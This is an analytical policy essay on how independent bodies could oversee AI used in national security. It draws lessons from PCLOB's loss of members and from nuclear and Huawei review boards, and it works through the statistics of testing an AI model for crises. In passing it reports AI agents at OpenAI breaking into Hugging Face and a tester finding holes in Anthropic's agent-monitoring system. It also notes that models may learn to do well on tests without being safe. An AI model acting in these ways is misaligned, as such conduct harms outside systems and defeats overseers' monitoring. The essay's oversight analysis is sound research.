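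On 21 January 2025 the White House emailed two Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and gave them two days to resign. Trump had nominated both in 2018, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. They refused, lost their seats and sued. The third Democrat also left, so the board, which needs three members for a quorum, had only one, the Republican Beth Williams.

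Judge Reggie Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten in May. He held that the law implicitly protected members from dismissal, since they would otherwise be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). An appeals court suspended his order on 1 July. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three D.C. Circuit judges reasoned that courts infer such protection only for officials who decide cases, whereas PCLOB analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten argued that their removal would deprive the board of a quorum, but this did not persuade the judges to reinstate them.

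The court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business. On 29 June 2026 the justices ruled six to three that Congress could not protect the commission's members from dismissal, and overruled a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority treated writing rules for private parties, judging cases against them and suing in the government's name as executive power, which the president must control.

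An advisory board does none of this, so Congress might still be able to protect the board's members from removal if the law expressly said so. But the exception for expert bodies without much executive power came from the precedent the Court has now overruled, and the Court declined to define executive power fully. In mid-November James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court to protect the board's independence by ruling for LeBlanc and Felten. A few days later Birle (2026), in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*, reported that a panel was considering removals from two little-known boards.

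The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum rules to limit a president's control over an agency. That makes sense for a regulator the president wants to use, since it cannot act until the Senate has confirmed enough members. But if the president would rather keep a watchdog idle, the same rule lets him stop its formal work by dismissing members or leaving seats empty. Vacancies can stop that work even without dismissals. PCLOB had also fallen to one member early in Trump's first term, after another member's term ended, The Intercept reported in *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

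PCLOB's staff kept publishing under rules the board adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. In April 2026 they issued the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, which also captures messages from Americans. The staff praised the programme's value and found that recent reforms had improved compliance. They also worried that the FBI was searching the data for information about Americans too rarely. Those searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). In an article listed in PCLOB's *Events and Press*, Williams also urged Congress to renew the law.

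Critics dismissed the study as one member's opinion. Its conclusions may still be right, and Williams had supported some wider uses of the data when the board was full. But the board's 2023 report on the same programme included proposals from both the majority and a two-member minority. By 2026 Williams was the only member, so no other member could offer a dissenting view.

PCLOB was one of several bodies that lost members around this time. LeBlanc and Felten alleged that the government had dismissed them to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed. Officials removed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members on the day Trump took office, and Hegseth dismissed the members of the Pentagon's boards that April. The nuclear facilities board lost its quorum when a member retired, and the White House sent no replacements to the Senate. A more ordinary explanation exists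 for some of the removals, since new administrations often replace advisers and the Biden administration removed hundreds from the Pentagon's boards in 2021. JASON also kept working and produced an unwelcome report on plutonium.

These cases are not enough to establish how unusual the period was. To find out, researchers could list every cleared advisory body that existed at each change of president since 2001, then record who left, how they left, and which inquiries were unfinished. The list would include boards whose members kept their seats, since such boards rarely make the news.

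### Three kinds of capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries typically acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Among the cases compared here, the board that oversaw Huawei's test centre came closest to being captured by a developer in this way. In 2017 it judged the risks "sufficiently mitigated" after Huawei, which had a seat on the board, rejected findings that later proved correct.

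Daniel Carpenter and David Moss warn in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people diagnose capture too readily. They want evidence that an industry deliberately shifted policy away from the public interest. By that standard, the Huawei case only suggests capture, because it is unclear why the board's other members accepted the company's view.

The nuclear weapon safety groups are an example of capture by an agency, because most members reported to the service whose requirements they had to accept. *The Fifth Branch* (Jasanoff 1990), a study of advisers to American regulators, argues that scientific advice cannot be wholly separated from policy. For the safety groups, the services drew the line between the two by treating a missile's range as a military matter, but the Drell panel did not accept that line.

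Team B was captured by a political faction, not by a company or by the agency under review, which was its target. PCLOB could also end up serving a faction, because removing dissenters can have much the same effect as choosing a one-sided panel.

The remedies can conflict. A government that bars people from AI companies from serving on the panel, to prevent capture by developers, may have to rely on its own officials, who depend on the agency. Having the panel report to politicians instead of the agency weakens the agency's hold on it but gives factions more reason to care who its members are.

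### Access by right and by permission

The nuclear facilities board had a legal right to information but recorded eight explicit denials in six months. Huawei's testers had no such right, yet they read the company's source code for years. The Cyber Safety Review Board got Microsoft to correct a misleading public statement, although it could not compel the company to answer.

Permission worked in these cases because Huawei wanted to reassure foreign governments and Microsoft wanted to keep its government customers.

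A legal right of access is most useful when the host has less reason to cooperate, as was the case with Huawei after the 5G ban. The nuclear facilities board could count the refusals, cite the law and report them to Congress, which had strengthened the law after the 2018 order. The Academies' committee on stored fuel, which had no such right, could only report that it had not seen everything it needed. But someone still has to enforce the right, and Congress had not restored the board's access by late November 2026.

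### Being right and being heeded

Fowler's warning about bombs on aircraft was correct, but SRAM-A stayed on alert for more than 15 years after he sent it. PCLOB's experience suggests that timing affects whether anyone acts on a finding. Congress has only authorised Section 702 for a few years at a time, so it must regularly decide whether to keep the programme. The board published its 2023 report before one of these deadlines. The political scientist John Kingdon described such moments as policy windows in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), and noted that some open on a schedule. Fowler had no such window, because the Air Force could keep a weapon in service without anyone voting to renew it.

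According to the legislators' brief, the 2024 law enacted "almost half" of the members' recommendations. But the brief lists only 10 of the 26 (38%), and Congress adopted some of those only in part. The 10 comprise six of the majority's 19 proposals and four of the seven that only two members supported. One of those four let officials search the data when vetting visa applicants. Recording minority views therefore affected the law, though Congress might have made some of these changes without the board.

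### Company money and outside status

Company funding does not always suppress findings, as Huawei's centre shows. But British officials received the centre's findings as soon as Huawei did, and another company could provide similar funding without that safeguard.

Being an outsider does not make someone accurate either. Team B's members were outsiders with excellent access, but they were wrong about the Backfire bomber and much else. Insiders at Sandia wrote the most important warning about American bombs.

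Some of the difference comes from the kind of question each group had to answer. Huawei's testers could compile the code again, and other statisticians could check the arithmetic in the bioterrorism assessment. Team B had to judge what Soviet leaders intended, and reliable evidence came years later. A joint assessment of AI involves both kinds of question. Testers can rerun a model to measure how often it ignores contradictory reports, but the harm from one such error in a crisis depends on how people and adversaries would behave. The estimate of harm needs more dissent because there are fewer facts to check it against.

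### The limits of the evidence

These 17 bodies are a small sample, and they are not fully independent of one another. John Foster and Edward Teller both sat on the board that pushed for Team B. Foster also chaired the Defense Science Board and served on the Drell panel, and Teller led the first reactor safety committee. Some of the similarities between these cases may arise because they drew on the same generation of nuclear physicists.

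The best-documented cases tend to involve a public fight, a leak or an accident. A board that quietly persuaded an agency to fix a dangerous fault might leave only a classified memorandum. Bodies that lasted for decades are easier to study because they left more reports and former members, so short-lived failures are probably missing from this comparison. One counterexample can disprove the claim that company funding always silences testers, but it can't show how often such funding silences them.

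AI differs from the other cases most in how quickly its products change. Fowler's letter was still useful in 1990 because many of the weapons had not changed. A developer may replace an AI model within weeks, so a warning about it could be out of date before an official with the right clearance reads it. An old version can also stay on a classified network after the public has moved to a newer one, so assessors have to know which version each unit uses.

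AI is easier to study than a warhead in that a developer can run a copy of a model three million times. Sandia could not stage the three million accidents it would have needed to confirm the one-in-a-million limit. The developer's result would apply only to that version of the model under the conditions tested, and repeating the same few scenarios would not reveal one the testers had left out.

The way a unit uses a model may change more slowly than the model itself. If a warning centre has cut its night staff and stopped practising its fallback procedure, replacing the model will not fix that. A body that takes a year to report could still usefully study such problems.

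## Designs proposed for AI, tested against the cases

Most current proposals for assessing AI focus more on the model than on the people who rely on it. They would put outside experts between the developers and the NSA, or inside the AI companies as guests, hired auditors or government officials. A standing board with security clearances could study the model and the mission together, but Congress would have to create it.

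| Design | Who sees what | Who pays | Who decides | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research centres that check the NSA's tests | The NSA's secret standards and the companies' models | The government | Cleared federal agencies | The government, because the tests are classified |
| Embedded assessors | The developer's systems, staff and records | Donors, in METR's case | The company | The assessors, after any redactions by the company |
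| Auditors under the White House accord | Whatever the company shows them | The company | The company | Not covered by the dated commitments |
| Government evaluators under the draft SAFE AI Act | Models before use or release, from inside the company | The government | The commerce secretary | Probably the Commerce Department |
| A standing cleared board | Both sides' secrets, by law | Congress | The agency and the developer, who must reply | The board, except for secrets |

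### Research centres between developers and the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), non-profit laboratories that work for a government sponsor, check the NSA's standards. The Pentagon would choose among them. In October the federation named candidates, including Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a security engineering centre at MITRE, the company that handles JASON's contracts.

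These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, so they could start sooner than a new body. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, and the centres don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for government use. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that such centres combine a private organisation's flexibility with an agency's sense of mission, and proposes a new one for the Commerce Department.

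The centres' weakness is that they depend on their sponsor. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a centre funded by Pentagon contracts would be judging part of its own sponsor. The federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, and they do save time. But DARPA nearly closed JASON in a dispute over three members, and the centres' staff would have more to lose than JASON's professors, who had other jobs.

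A centre could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark and its threshold before any model arrives. If it also had to check the results for each model, it would need part of the 30 days that the order allows for government access.

The public would learn little from a second secret check. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* notes that even many cybersecurity specialists who protect critical infrastructure will not know how the models scored. The centres would also inherit the benchmark's narrow focus on cyber capabilities.

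### Assessors inside the companies

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend giving outside evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, usually in the company's offices. A company that refused a request would have to explain why. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, and the company could redact sensitive information but not criticism. Serious concerns would go to a senior employee and then to the company's board. As the arrangement matured, evaluators would take these concerns to a government body if the company failed to act.

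Two short pilots have taken place. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The two groups couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

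Both companies have since agreed to more. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic had given six METR employees staff-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

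A METR review from October shows what non-public evidence can add. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that argument against the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited abilities and much less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

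The withheld examples therefore changed the reasons for the verdict more than the verdict itself. This will matter more as models improve, because Anthropic will have to rely less on their limited abilities for reassurance and more on its monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review, but did neither. The reviewers still had only the evidence Anthropic had put in its report.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different parts of the report, so comparing them does not show how much the extra access contributed.

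Readers have to trust METR about evidence they can't see. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque expert judgment. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may only teach models to do well on the existing tests. If reviewers can't show their evidence, other researchers can't check whether their method was sound. Classification would make this worse by hiding the mission as well as the model.

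Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify people that close to a client. METR has criticised Anthropic, which suggests that these ties haven't silenced it, but Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors get their authority from law.

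METR also compared companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessor who examines several rival companies can notice a weakness they all share, as the Drell panel did with the weapons in the stockpile, but could also carry one company's secrets to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they take out of the building and making them wait before they join a competitor.

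These assessors still see only the developer's side. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that known kinds of misalignment are less likely to cause catastrophic harm when customers use its models than when Anthropic uses them itself. METR would need clearances and the Pentagon's cooperation to check whether that holds for a customer that runs a missile warning centre.

### Auditors that the companies hire

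The voluntary pact that President Trump reached with AI companies in September now has deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, though there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

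Speed is the best argument for this design. Six large companies can hire auditors within weeks, while passing a bill might take years. Huawei's testers reported what they found even though the company paid them, but GCHQ controlled their clearances and saw their findings at once. The dated commitments under the accord don't give the government control over auditors' clearances or immediate access to their findings.

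An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A draft bill that Anthropic has offered to members of Congress would partly address this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Urgent warnings would then reach the government, but evaluators would still want to be rehired. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more thorough remedy, a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

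The task force that agreed the dates could help the auditors get access to classified information. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and could help auditors obtain clearances and tell them which government uses of AI a failure would harm most. But one of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic while negotiating with the company. So before agreeing to share its auditor's report, a developer might want firm rules about who could read it and what they could use it for.

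### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives want to put government evaluators inside AI companies. They published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November, and the draft text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, describes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

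*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organisations. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model was released, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

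Government evaluators would not need the company's goodwill to keep their jobs, and the law would give them access. The nuclear facilities board has inspectors at some weapons sites for similar reasons. Under the draft, the evaluators would test and advise, and the secretary would decide. Harvey Brooks favoured the same division for reactors.

Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power would start almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The evaluators would work for a department that removed the head of its testing centre after four days. They would also need far more money than the centre's current $10 million a year.

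They would have no automatic right to military secrets either. A clearance would not give a Commerce Department evaluator a need to know how a warning centre works, so the Pentagon would have to agree to share that information or Congress would have to require it to do so.

### A standing board with clearances

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. In 1990, the Drell panel recommended a permanent advisory committee for nuclear weapons. Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, has asked Congress to fund independent evaluation of AI, and a standing board could carry out that work.

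Congress could model such a board on features that earlier bodies have tried. Its members would have fixed terms and security clearances. The law would entitle them to a developer's test records and the government's reports of failures, and would require the developer and the government to answer the board's findings by a set date. If either missed the deadline, the matter would go automatically to the congressional committees with access to the classified information.

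This design comes closest to a joint assessment because the board could see both the model and the mission without relying on either side's goodwill. But a president could disable the board by leaving seats empty, as has happened to the nuclear facilities board. Congress could reduce that risk by letting members stay until their successors arrive and letting staff investigate and report when the board lacks a quorum. Neither rule would stop a president from dismissing members, and it is unclear whether the courts would uphold a law that protected them.

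The board would need staff who understand frontier models and can get clearances. Vetting can be slow, as Anthropic found, and many of the best candidates own shares in the companies they would assess. Some staff might come from the reserve of outside experts planned under NSPM-11, if it had strict rules on conflicts of interest.

The board would also be an attractive target for spies, because its files would list each model's weaknesses and the missions that depend on it. The board could keep the files on each model in a separate compartment, but then few of its members would see enough to notice a fault that several models shared.

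### Working through a warning system

Suppose a warning centre uses an AI model to summarise incoming intelligence reports for a duty officer. The developer has noticed that once the model reaches a conclusion, it sometimes leaves out later reports that contradict that conclusion. The assessors could come from any of these bodies, provided some of them had access to both sides' information.

The developer and the centre first agree on what counts as a failure, which here means leaving out a contradictory report that the officer needed. The centre's analysts decide which reports the officer needed. The developer lists the conditions that seem to trigger the fault, such as a long run of consistent reports before the contradictory one. The centre then works out when its officers would face those conditions, and an intelligence officer judges whether an adversary could create them on purpose.

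The tests take place in an enclave, a sealed part of a classified network. The developer installs the version that the centre uses, with the same filters and instructions, and its cleared engineers run the scenarios. If they find a fault, they change one detail at a time to learn what causes it. They invent scenarios with the same structure for their uncleared colleagues, much as NNSA gave Anthropic a list of danger signs instead of weapons secrets.

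The invented results below use one unit of harm for an hour of wasted work.

| Scenario | Summaries a year | Failures in testing | Failure rate used | Harm per failure | Harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine day | 9,900 | 20 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 1 | 20 |
| Foreign military exercise | 90 | 20 in 1,000 | 2% | 50 | 90 |
| Crisis at night | 10 | 0 in 300 | Up to 1% | 10,000 | Up to 1,000 |

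Crises account for about 90% of the harm that the assessors cannot rule out. The model made no mistakes in the crisis tests, but the assessors ran too few of them to show that such mistakes are rare enough.

### Why 300 crises are too few

The rule for testing weapon components also applies to crisis scenarios. After n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

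p ≈ 3/n

This comes from setting the chance of a clean run, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 0.05. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With 300 tests the limit is 1%, the figure in the table. If the centre can accept only one failure in 1,000 crisis summaries, it needs to run about 3,000 crisis scenarios without a failure. The possible harm from crises would then fall from 1,000 to 100.

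If the model fails once, the assessors need about 4,750 tests in total to support the same limit. They should agree on that rule before they start, because even a good model will sometimes fail. A model that fails once in 10,000 crises on average has a tenth of the failure rate the centre allows, but it has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests.

The formula also assumes that the scenarios are independent and resemble the crises the centre will actually face. Suppose the assessors write 30 basic crises and make 100 versions of each by changing names and times. If all versions of a crisis test the same weakness, they have only 30 independent tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 10%. In less extreme cases, a standard correction gives the effective number of tests:

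n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each crisis, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 275 independent tests, and the highest plausible failure rate is about 1.1%, 11 times the centre's limit.

The developer can't write 3,000 realistic crisis scenarios alone because it doesn't know what the centre's reports look like, which sensors have raised false alarms or how an adversary has tried to deceive the analysts. If each scenario took a cleared analyst an hour to write and check, six analysts would need about three months. An AI model in the enclave could quickly draft more versions, but it would lack the experience of crises that only the centre has.

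A fallback procedure may be cheaper than running more tests. Suppose that at night the officer had to telephone the stations that sent the reports before acting on a summary, and that this cut the harm of a crisis failure from 10,000 to 1,000. With only 300 tests, the possible harm from crises would fall to 100 a year, the same as with 3,000 tests and no fallback. The assessors would have to watch officers use the procedure before relying on that estimate, because a tired officer might skip the call when the summary sounded convincing.

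### Dissent and publication

The developer's engineer might argue that officers would make the call, while a former watch officer on the panel might point out that the centre had not practised the procedure for a year. The assessors should report both estimates, harm of 1,000 if officers follow the procedure and 10,000 if they don't, because the average of 5,500 would describe neither situation. Either expert could attach a signed minority opinion, as members of nuclear weapon safety groups do. An exercise at the centre could settle much of the disagreement.

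The classified report would go to the centre's commander, the official responsible for the system, the developer's cleared staff and the relevant committees of Congress. It would contain the scenarios, failure rates, estimates of harm and dissents. The developer's other engineers would get an unclassified description of the fault and the invented scenarios that reproduce it.

The public version has to reveal less, because an adversary who knew that the model ignored late contradictory reports could exploit the fault. It could still give the number of tests, whether the system met its limit, whether anyone dissented and whether the agency had replied on time. In some cases it would have to omit even the model's name until the centre had fixed the fault. The assessors should agree on a publication date before they know the results, so that neither the agency nor the developer can hold back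 bad news or publish its own account first.

### Testing the next version

A new version of the model needs new tests, since an update can fix one fault and introduce another. The analysts can reuse most of their scenarios and run them quickly, but checking 3,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 250 hours, or about a week for six people. Until they finish, the centre can keep using the old version and its fallback procedure.

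Frequent updates also give a bad model more chances to pass by luck. A version that fails on average once in 1,000 crises has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If a developer submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Assessors can reduce that chance by pooling results from versions that differ only slightly, or by requiring more tests of a developer whose earlier versions failed. They should also replace some of the scenarios each time and keep the new ones secret from the developer, because engineers who have studied the old failures may have fixed only those cases.
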